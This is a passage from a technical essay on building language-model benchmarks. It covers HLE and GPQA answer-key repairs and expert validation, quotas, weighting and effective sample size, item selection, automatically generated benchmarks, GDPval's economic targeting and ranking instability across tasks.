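In the second stage, two independent teams of experts propose repairs to flawed items. They fix the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. Models may generate further proposals. Internal experts choose among the proposals or combine them, changing as little as possible, and reject any repair that would alter what the question is meant to test.

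The current version of the paper reports 668 items kept unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 left uncertain. (The first version reported 641 unchanged and 1,170 revised.) Only 27% of HLE passed without changes. Many revisions corrected only the rationale, which plays no part in scoring, so the other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers.

Zhai and colleagues summarize the effect on scores as an average rise of 7 to 10 percentage points. On text-only questions, the rises they report for individual models range from 7.8 to 11.5 points.

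| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
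| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

"Repaired" here means that the problem or the answer changed. For five of the seven models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on repaired items, as we would expect if repaired items made up about 26% of the test and scores on the rest stayed the same. The rise therefore seems to come from the repairs, not from dropping doubtful items.

The models' ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models separated, but the repairs changed the mix of difficulty. Before the repairs, every model did much worse on these items than on the whole benchmark, and afterwards every model did better on them. One explanation is that wrong answer keys had made ordinary questions look very hard, as one would expect from the filter against models. Another is that the experts saw the models' answers while choosing repairs and leaned towards them. Both could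 be true. Experts who had never seen the models' answers could test the second explanation by solving a sample of the repaired items.

The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry and computer science. The physics figure is probably based on few questions, since Zhai and colleagues found relatively few defects in that subject.

Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to five fields where experts can check correctness objectively: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. In engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and HLE's "other" category, doubtful items usually went into the uncertain group. They don't report how many items from each subject are in each of the three groups, so the effect on the subject mix has to be estimated.

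By EvalScope's count, 563 HLE items (22.5%) are in the three categories without repairs. If they passed the first stage at the average rate of 27%, about 150 would remain among the 1,811 kept or revised items, and their share would fall to 8%. The true figure could differ a good deal, but the paper's other results also suggest heavy losses. Among items that failed the first stage, reviewers were unsure about roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in these categories. In mathematics, they were unsure about few answers, judging 59.6% valid and 36.8% invalid.

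Physics looks more like the humanities than like mathematics here, even though it was on the list of checkable fields and eligible for repair. Only 30% of the physics problems that failed the first stage had a clearly valid statement, and most of the rest were of uncertain validity.

### GPQA's experts and non-experts

GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, used disagreement to select questions from the start. In the NYU blog post *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, one of GPQA's creators describes the process. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise it once before a third expert tried. Three non-experts, highly skilled people from other fields, also tried it with full web access and spent more than 35 minutes on average.

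A question probably has one right answer if expert validators reach the writer's answer, and it probably requires expertise if non-expert validators fail despite searching the web. On the full collection, experts matched the writer's answer 65% of the time and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

An expert's wrong answer doesn't always mean a bad question. In a quarter of the cases where experts differed from the writer, their comments described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

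$$65\% + 0.25 \times 35\% \approx 74\%$$

GPQA has three nested sets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists 546 questions in the extended set, 448 in the main set and 198 in Diamond. A question qualified for Diamond if both experts answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that most of the non-experts had to answer incorrectly. The expert rule tends to remove flawed and very hard questions, and the non-expert rule removes easy ones. Together, the two rules cut the extended set by 64%.

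*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that Diamond has 86 physics questions, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. Biology is less than 10% of the set, and a biology score of 50% has a standard error of more than 11 percentage points. The organizers may have collected few biology questions, or biology questions may have failed review more often. These explanations call for different remedies, but Diamond's counts alone can't distinguish them. Comparing biology's share of the 546-question and 448-question sets with its share of Diamond's 198 questions would show whether stricter agreement requirements reduced it.

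The mix matters because the reasoning models in that study scored over 25 points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. Replacing 20 physics questions with chemistry questions would lower such a model's Diamond score by about 2.5 points.

The selection also changes what the human scores mean. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page gives the experts' accuracy on the 198 questions as 65%, but that figure comes from the full collection. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* gives 81.3% for Diamond. The Diamond figure is higher mostly because at least one expert had to answer each question correctly for it to be included. If the figure averages both experts, both were right on about 63% of the questions, and the rest were included because someone judged one expert's wrong answer to be a slip.

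### Flawed or merely hard

When experts can't reproduce an answer, the question may be flawed or may just be very hard. Suppose 10% of the items are flawed, and an expert misses 90% of the flawed items and 30% of the sound ones. If one expert misses an item, the chance that it is flawed is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.30} = 25\%$$

If two experts independently miss a question, the chance that it is flawed rises to 50%. Half of such questions are therefore sound, and a team that deletes them all would lose some of its best hard questions.

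*Theoria*'s results support the same point about automated checks. Of the 31 answers it did not certify, 26 were correct according to GPQA's answer key. Failure to certify an answer mostly indicated that its reasoning was hard to formalize.

A flawed question can also still be usable. The NYU post describes a GPQA physics question that misused a technical term and had an error in one of its formulas. The first expert got it wrong, admitted a careless mistake and said it was a good question. The second pointed out the misused term, but the only chance to revise had passed. Another physicist later said that the intended answer was still recognizable, because the options had to satisfy certain mathematical conditions. The question therefore still tests some physics as multiple choice, though it would have been unusable as a short-answer item with that formula as its reference answer.

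Patterns in models' answers can help reviewers decide which items to check first. For example, an item may be flawed if stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses similar statistics to rank suspect items in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed that up to 84% of the top-ranked items were flawed. Even at its best, about one in six flagged items was sound, so the ranking is good enough for choosing what experts should read but not for deleting items automatically. The 84% also doesn't measure how many flawed items the method missed.

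Experts can repair a contested item instead of keeping it as it is or deleting it. They can add a missing assumption, or correct a wrong answer key if the right answer is clear. If two schools of thought give different answers, they can specify which one the question refers to. These repairs leave a smaller group of items that no available expert can settle, such as the 689 in HLE-Verified.

### When a smaller, cleaner set measures better

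Zhai and colleagues defend leaving doubtful items out. They argue that a flawed item biases the scores, whereas leaving out a valid item mainly reduces coverage and causes no measurement error. The argument is sound if the missing valid items resemble the ones that stay. If a team deletes a share $u$ of the sound items, and a model's accuracy is $p_k$ on the sound items it keeps and $p_d$ on those it deletes, the model's score will be too high by

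$$u\,(p_k - p_d)$$

This is zero only when the two accuracies are equal. Contested items tend to be hard, so $p_d$ will usually be lower.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 are contested. The team doesn't know that 40 of these are flawed and 60 are sound but hard. Models A and B both get 80% of the uncontested items right and none of the flawed ones. Model A gets 30% of the sound contested items right, and model B gets 60%.

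| Items used | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 960 sound items | 76.9% | 78.8% | 1.9 points |
| All 1,000 items | 73.8% | 75.6% | 1.8 points |
| The 900 uncontested items | 80.0% | 80.0% | None |

Model A's score is off by 3.1 points whether the contested items are kept or deleted. Keeping them is much better for comparing the models, though, because the flawed items lower both scores by similar amounts, while deleting the contested items hides the only difference between the two models.

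The case for deleting contested items is much stronger if most of them are flawed. If 90 of the 100 contested items were flawed, model A's true score would be 79.5%. Deleting all 100 would still give 80.0%, but keeping them would give 72.3%.

The case against keeping flawed questions is also stronger when they favour some models. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorized the wrong answers from their training data, in which case keeping these questions rewards memory over reasoning.

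The NYU post proposes keeping flawed items but treating the share of answers that experts agree with as a rough ceiling on meaningful scores. If experts agree with 74% of the answers, gains below 74% still reflect better science, but gains above it may increasingly come from models learning to predict the question writers' mistakes. Keeping the flawed items does no harm while scores are low, but it makes high scores hard to interpret.

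For Diamond, the post's author estimated that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound and guessed that the share was near the top of that range. The best score Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which disagreed with the answer key on only about seven questions. Unless models have memorized or predicted the wrong answers, few of Diamond's keys can be wrong. But Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated, so the cleaner set has little room left to separate the best models. Some of the 348 questions left out of Diamond could still separate them, because those questions include the ones that experts got wrong. Finding out which of those are sound would take more expert time, and GPQA had already cost about $120,000, with experts earning almost $100 an hour.

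## Balancing by quota, selection and weighting

The mix of items in a benchmark after review depends on which items pass. A team that wants a particular mix has to plan for it while collecting items, or adjust the mix afterwards by dropping some items or weighting others more heavily.

### Quotas and gap-filling rounds

A quota is the number of finished items that a team wants in a cell. Collecting to quotas usually works like this:

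1. The team fixes the target mix and the total number of items, which together give a quota for each cell.
2. It divides each quota by the share of items it expects to survive review. If 60% of hard short-answer chemistry items survive, a quota of 50 requires about 84 drafts.
3. Writers draft the items, annotators label them and reviewers check them.
4. The team counts the items that passed in each cell, closes the full cells and commissions more for the others, at a higher price if necessary.
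5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until every cell is full or the money runs out, and then publishes any shortfall.

The count has to come after the review, because rejection rates differ between cells.

If the items already exist, the team only has to select them. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' recall of facts, took 300 questions from four older question sets, with fixed quotas of 100, 80, 70 and 50. Within each set, a program spread its picks across answer types and question categories. The quotas guaranteed the mix of sources, but difficulty was left to chance.

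Gong and colleagues built the transportation benchmark TRIP-Evaluate in several rounds. They used the early versions mainly to test how they wrote and scored items. In later versions, they added items on neglected topics and evened out the item counts across four roles, such as traffic management and trip planning. The final counts range from 171 for the vehicle role to 281 for traffic management, while an equal split would give each role about 209. Gong and colleagues don't give a target mix or the counts for earlier versions, so it is unclear how much the rounds helped or whether the remaining difference is intentional.

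Some combinations of format and ability still had very few items. Only 43 of the 837 items use point clouds (three-dimensional scans of a scene), and splitting these by the ability they test leaves groups as small as six. Every model scored 30 to 58 points lower on point clouds than on text. This gap lowers an overall score by only 1.5 to 3 points because point clouds make up 5% of the items, but it would lower the score by 10 to 19 points if they made up a third.

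A team can sometimes fill a format quota by converting items it already has. *LLMEval-3* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2025) started with about 78,000 exam questions from Chinese universities and expanded them to more than 220,000, partly by turning each multiple-choice question with $n$ options into $n$ fill-in-the-blank questions. This takes little work, but four variants of one question test less than four new questions would. It can also upset the subject mix, since subjects with many multiple-choice questions gain more variants than subjects with mostly essay questions.

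Each model in LLMEval-3 answers its own random draw of 1,000 questions, so the subject mix varies slightly from model to model. A subject that makes up 5% of the question bank would get about 50 questions, with a standard deviation of about seven. Drawing a fixed number from each subject would remove that variation.

### Trimming and weighting

Suppose a benchmark has 900 items in subject A and 100 in subject B, and the team wants the two subjects to count equally. The team can discard 800 A items at random, which leaves 200 items in total. Or it can keep all 1,000 and weight each item by its subject's target share divided by that subject's actual share. The weights are 0.5/0.9 for A and 0.5/0.1 for B, so each B item counts nine times as much as an A item.

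Weighting keeps every item, but a tenth of them now determine half of the score, which makes the score less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(900 \times 1 + 100 \times 9)^2}{900 \times 1^2 + 100 \times 9^2} = \frac{1800^2}{9000} = 360$$

This assumes the model is about equally accurate in both subjects. The table compares the options for a model that gets half the items right.

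| Option | Items to run | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim A to 100 items | 200 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| Weight each B item nine times | 1,000 | 360 | 2.6 points |
| Write 100 more B items, then weight | 1,100 | 655 | 2.0 points |

Writing another 100 items in A instead would raise the effective sample only from 360 to 364. The effective sample could never pass 400 however many items A had, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 items in B.

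Weighting is more precise than trimming, and the team can adjust the weights later if it changes the target. But a trimmed benchmark costs a fifth as much to run, anyone can compute its score as a plain average, and the team can hold back the 800 spare items in case the public ones leak into training data. Trimming may also lose less precision than the formula predicts if many of the items in A are near-duplicates.

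With either method, mistakes in B matter more. If five of the 100 B items have wrong reference answers, a model that answers those items correctly loses 2.5 points overall, compared with 0.5 on the pooled score. A team with limited time for review should therefore spend a larger share of it on the small cells.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a trimmed version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. About a third of the original answers were dates and a quarter were people's names, so a model that was bad at dates would lose many points. The set also contained many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. The team removed duplicates and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers, which left 1,855 questions. They then cut these to 1,218 to balance answer types first and topics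 second.

The paper gives the score of one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after each step. The score combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share of attempted questions it got right.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve or drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
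| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Balancing lowered the score by one point, while fixing the answers and how they are marked changed it by more than four. When a category had too many questions, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep those that three leading models had all failed. The one-point fall therefore combines the effects of better balance and harder questions, which could partly cancel out. Trimming at random within each category, and raising the difficulty in a separate step, would have allowed them to measure each effect on its own.

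### How many attributes a team can cross

If a team sets a quota for every combination of attributes, it soon runs out of items. With 14 subjects, three difficulty levels and three formats, there are 14 × 3 × 3 = 126 cells. A benchmark of 1,000 items has about eight in each, and a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 points. Reducing this to five points would take 100 items per cell, or 12,600 in total.

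Setting quotas for each attribute separately takes fewer items than setting them for every combination. Each subject gets about 71 items, with a standard error of six points, and each difficulty level and format gets about 333. But the combinations can still be badly unbalanced. A benchmark of 50 easy history items and 50 hard chemistry items is evenly split by subject and by difficulty, yet it can't show whether a model that fails the chemistry items is bad at chemistry or at hard questions.

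Small cells still help prevent this, even though their individual scores are too noisy to report. With eight items in each of the 126 cells, every subject has the same mix of levels and formats, so subjects can be compared fairly. A team that also wants to publish a finer breakdown could cross only the two attributes it cares about most. Crossing subject with difficulty, for example, gives 42 cells of about 24 items, each with a standard error of ten points.

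### Quotas filled from wrong labels

Quotas are based on labels, so a team can fill one exactly and still get the wrong mix. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are truly hard, and annotators label both easy and hard items correctly 80% of the time. They label 160 of the hard items "hard", but also 160 of the 800 easy ones. Half of the 320 items labeled "hard" are therefore easy, and 40 (6%) of the 680 items labeled "easy" are hard.

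If the team now draws equal numbers from the two piles, the share of truly hard items is

$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 5.9\% \approx 28\%$$

instead of the intended 50%. A model that gets 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right would score 76% on this sample instead of 65%.

More rounds of labelling help, since a majority vote of three independent raters raises the accuracy from 80% to 89.6%.

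| Accuracy of the labels | Items labelled hard | Truly hard among these | Truly hard in a half-and-half sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (one rater) | 320 | 50% | 28% |
| 89.6% (three independent raters) | 262 | 68% | 36% |
| 95% | 230 | 83% | 42% |
| 100% | 200 | 100% | 50% |

Extra annotation rounds raise the share of hard items in the sample from 28% to 36%, about a third of the way to the target. Easy items outnumber hard ones four to one, so even a low error rate means raters label many easy items as hard. If the raters share misconceptions and their majority is right only 81.5% of the time, the share reaches only 29%, almost no improvement.

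A team that has measured its error rate, for instance by testing a sample of the items on models, can adjust its quotas instead. With labels that are 80% accurate, it could take all 320 items labelled hard, since half of them are actually easy. With the majority labels, it could get a balanced set of about 364 items by drawing 72% of them from those labelled hard. It still wouldn't know which items are actually hard, so a separate score for hard items would be unreliable. With only 200 hard items available, a balanced set can't exceed 400 items, even with perfect labels.

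### Choosing items by their information

An evaluator who mainly wants to compare models cheaply can keep the items that reveal most about their abilities. In the MetaEval study, Wang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They collected many models' answers to every item.
2. They fitted a relative of the item response model, which estimates each item's discrimination, how tempting each option is and which abilities the item needs.
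3. A clustering program grouped items with similar estimates, and they kept one item from each group.
4. They tested other models on the items they had kept, and used the results to predict each model's score on the whole benchmark.

The predictions based on 300 of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 items were off by 1.2 points on average. A random sample of 300 would typically be off by 2.3 points for a model that gets about half the items right, so careful selection roughly halves the error.

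This procedure makes a benchmark cheaper to run but doesn't balance it. It predicts the score on the full set, so if mathematics dominates that set, it also dominates the prediction.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each item by its discrimination, which changes what the score measures. On MMLU-Pro the top six models kept their places, but on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, the first-place model fell to sixth. Many MuSR items have negative discrimination, meaning that models with more of the relevant ability are less likely to answer them correctly. Applied literally, a negative weight lowers a model's score when it answers correctly. These items probably account for some of the change in ranking, and reviewing them is more important than weighting them.

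A team can combine the two aims by setting quotas for subjects first and then choosing the most informative items within each subject. For the tutoring service whose pupils mostly ask about arithmetic, this would keep arithmetic at 90% of the benchmark but favour problems that the models sometimes get wrong. The score would still compare the models on arithmetic, but it would no longer estimate how often pupils receive a correct answer, because the benchmark would leave out most of the easy questions.

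### Items generated to order

Filling an empty cell requires new items, which language models can now write for less than a cent each. Getting them to write items of a particular difficulty is harder.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated the problem as a search. One model proposes topics within a field such as history and writes a few questions on each, using Wikipedia articles that the model under test can't see. The tested model's accuracy on each topic then goes into the prompt for the next round, so the proposals move towards topics it finds hard. Among topics that are important enough, judged for example by Wikipedia page views, the search favours those with a high value of

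$$\text{novelty} + \beta_1 \times \text{difficulty} + \beta_2 \times \text{separability}$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the spread of the models' accuracies. Novelty is high when a topic ranks models differently from what older benchmarks would predict. The user sets $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ according to how much each goal matters.

The search found, for instance, that Google's Gemini Pro did worse than some much smaller models on the Permian extinction and on Fordism. Without feedback, the question-writing model tended to suggest well-known topics that were too easy. But because the search keeps the worst results from many small question sets, some of those results will be low by chance, and fresh questions on the same topics would probably give higher scores. The selected topics are useful for identifying weak spots but aren't a representative sample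 of history.

BenchMaker, a system that Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) present in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, measures difficulty while it generates. It works as follows:

1. A model lists attributes that the questions could have and strategies for making them harder, such as adding reasoning steps.
2. It writes several candidate questions, checking its work at each step, and keeps the one that differs most from earlier questions.
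3. It then attempts the question several times without seeing the answer. The share of attempts that disagree with the answer becomes the difficulty label.
4. If the most common attempt disagrees with the answer, the model compares the two solutions and picks one.
5. The hardest questions so far become examples for the next ones, so difficulty rises as the set grows.

Yuan and colleagues compared the labels with observed difficulty, measured as the error rate of 21 models. To show what their correlations would mean for a quota, the last column of the table estimates the share of items labelled as the harder half that really belong there. Chance would give 50%. The estimate assumes that labels and true difficulty both follow bell curves.

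| Source of the difficulty labels (mathematics) | Rank correlation with observed difficulty | Correctly placed in the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked to write at a given level | 0.115 | 54% |
| Human labels in the MATH benchmark | 0.178 | 56% |
| BenchMaker | 0.450 | 65% |

Asking a model for a hard question therefore gives almost no control over difficulty. Having the model attempt the question sorts items by difficulty much better, and better than the human labels did on MATH, but it still puts about a third of them in the wrong half. A team with a strict quota for hard items would need to test the generated questions on other models before accepting them.

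Here too, wrong answers make questions look hard. When Yuan and colleagues added the checks on answers, the error rate on the hardest questions fell from 54.8% to 43.4%, and they had to use the later steps to raise it again. They also manually reviewed 80 finished questions and found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing, together 7.5% of the sample.

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, which comes closest to automating a quota plan. Given a request and a target size, one agent divides the request into subtasks and a second looks for existing datasets that could supply material. A third assigns quotas to each subtask and dataset, based on how important the subtask is and how much the dataset contains. Other components write and review the items. If too few pass, the system works through unused material for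 a limited number of extra rounds and reports whatever is still missing.

The quotas need to allow for rejections, just as quotas for human-written items do. In one test, 87% of the candidates for an audio benchmark passed the final review, but only 72% of those for a benchmark about artworks did. At those rates, getting 200 finished items would take about 230 candidates for the audio benchmark and 278 for the artwork benchmark.

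On six benchmarks that the system built from older ones, models scored 5.8 to 72.7 points lower than on the original material. Eight of nine models with downloadable weights averaged below 65% on the seven image benchmarks, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that generated them, scored between 91.5% and 98.5%. These benchmarks separate weaker models well but leave the strongest models little room to score higher. Reviewers judged 98.2% of the items correct, but GPT-6.1 Sol also helped them check the answers, so they may have missed errors that it tends to make.

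### Economic weight in GDPval

Quotas, selection and weighting all need a target distribution, and teams disagree about which to choose. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, bases its target on the US economy. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. From each, it takes up to five occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gives 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

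The benchmark includes the same number of tasks for every occupation, 30 in the full set and five in the public one. Wages therefore determine which occupations are included but not how much each one counts toward the score.

Weighting the tasks by economic value would be more consistent, but it would cost a lot of precision. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate each task's value from the time it takes and the typical wage. For $n$ tasks whose values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective sample size is

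$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \sigma^2/\mu^2}$$

The 220 public tasks have a mean value of $398 and a standard deviation of $599, so weighting them by value would reduce the effective sample size to about 67. For the full set of 1,320 tasks, it would fall to about 110 because a few tasks are extremely valuable, with the top one worth about $32,000, some 80 times the average. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, so a value-weighted score would probably be lower than the published one.

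Even with those weights, GDPval would not represent the whole economy, because it leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on private information, specialised software or talking to colleagues. At least three people reviewed every task, but they could only improve the tasks they were given, so their reviews could not fill these gaps.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds a gap-filling round called GDPWorks, with 83 tasks covering 36 more occupations. The new tasks take longer (a median of 4.0 hours against 2.3) and usually come with six reference files instead of one. If a model does worse on them, the cause could be the new occupations or the longer tasks. The paper states that GDPWorks is not a GDP-weighted sample, so adding it broadens coverage but moves the benchmark away from its original target.

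### Balanced and natural test sets

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, show how much a balanced test set can inflate a method's results. They studied methods for reducing unfairness between men and women, or between racial groups, in software that predicts facts about people, such as whether someone has a high income. Earlier studies had reported good results for methods based on language models, using test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome.

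Li and colleagues ran the language-model methods on balanced sets of 512 people and on random sets of the same size that kept the natural mix. Three measures of bias were on average 138%, 50% and 36% higher on the random sets than on the balanced ones.

Part of this is arithmetic, because the first measure is the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome. If 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, a model that is always right shows a gap of 20 points on a random sample, but no gap on a set balanced so that equal shares of men and women have high incomes.

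The second measure is the gap in how often the software recognises people who do have high incomes, which shouldn't depend on the mix in this way. But it counts only the size of the gap, not its direction, so random error makes it larger. Suppose the software recognises 70% of high earners in both groups. With 128 high earners in each group, chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 points. With 100 high-earning men and 20 high-earning women, it produces about 9. A random set of 512 people may well contain that few high-earning women, so some of the 50% rise could be noise.

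On the natural mix, older statistical methods had about half as much bias as the language-model methods. Li and colleagues didn't run the older methods on the balanced sets, so it's unknown whether changing the mix would reverse the comparison. But their results show that a low bias score on a balanced set is poor evidence of how a system will behave with the people it is actually used on.

### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

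When a benchmark combines very different tasks, its ranking of models can depend heavily on how it combines their results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the task scores. Others use only each task's ranking of the models and count how often one model beats another.

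For benchmarks that use only rankings, they apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining the rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

- no single task dictates the result;
- a model that wins on every task finishes ahead;
- the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

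Methods that count wins fail the third condition. In an example with nine tasks, models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and model 3 wins 7. Adding a fourth model gives model 1 six more wins and model 2 nine more, so model 2 takes the lead, although the first three models keep the same order on every task.

Average scores are also sensitive to errors in the reference answers. Suppose model A leads by four points on one task and model B leads by three on another, so A has the higher average. If half of the first task's reference answers become random, A's lead there shrinks to about two points and B has the higher average. The random answers favour neither model, but they have the same effect on the ranking as halving the first task's weight.

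Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could move models in the ranking on seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that use rankings. The more the best models differed from task to task, the more a benchmark's overall ranking could change. A single-task benchmark has a stable ranking only because it measures nothing else. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary changes would usually have smaller effects. Still, when tasks produce different rankings, no overall ranking is neutral, and a team has to justify its weights.

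### Choosing a target

Matching a benchmark to real use makes its score easiest to interpret, but usage records reflect what people already trust models to do. If a model is bad at tax advice, few people will ask it for any, and tax will have a small share of a benchmark that matches its usage. Choosing work by wages, as GDPval does, avoids this by including work that people don't yet give to models.

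For choosing between two nearly tied models, few selection methods work better than picking the most informative items. This method is safest when all the items come from a single subject, or when quotas keep the subject mix fixed.

Equal shares are a good hedge for a team that doesn't know who will use its benchmark, though they aren't necessarily realistic. If a team has the budget for 300 items in three subjects, it could collect 100 of each. A user who then weights the subjects 90%, 5% and 5% gets an effective sample size of 123. If the team instead collects 270, 15 and 15, a user who wants equal weights gets an effective sample size of only 66. The team can leave the final weighting to its users if it publishes the number of items and each model's accuracy in every cell.
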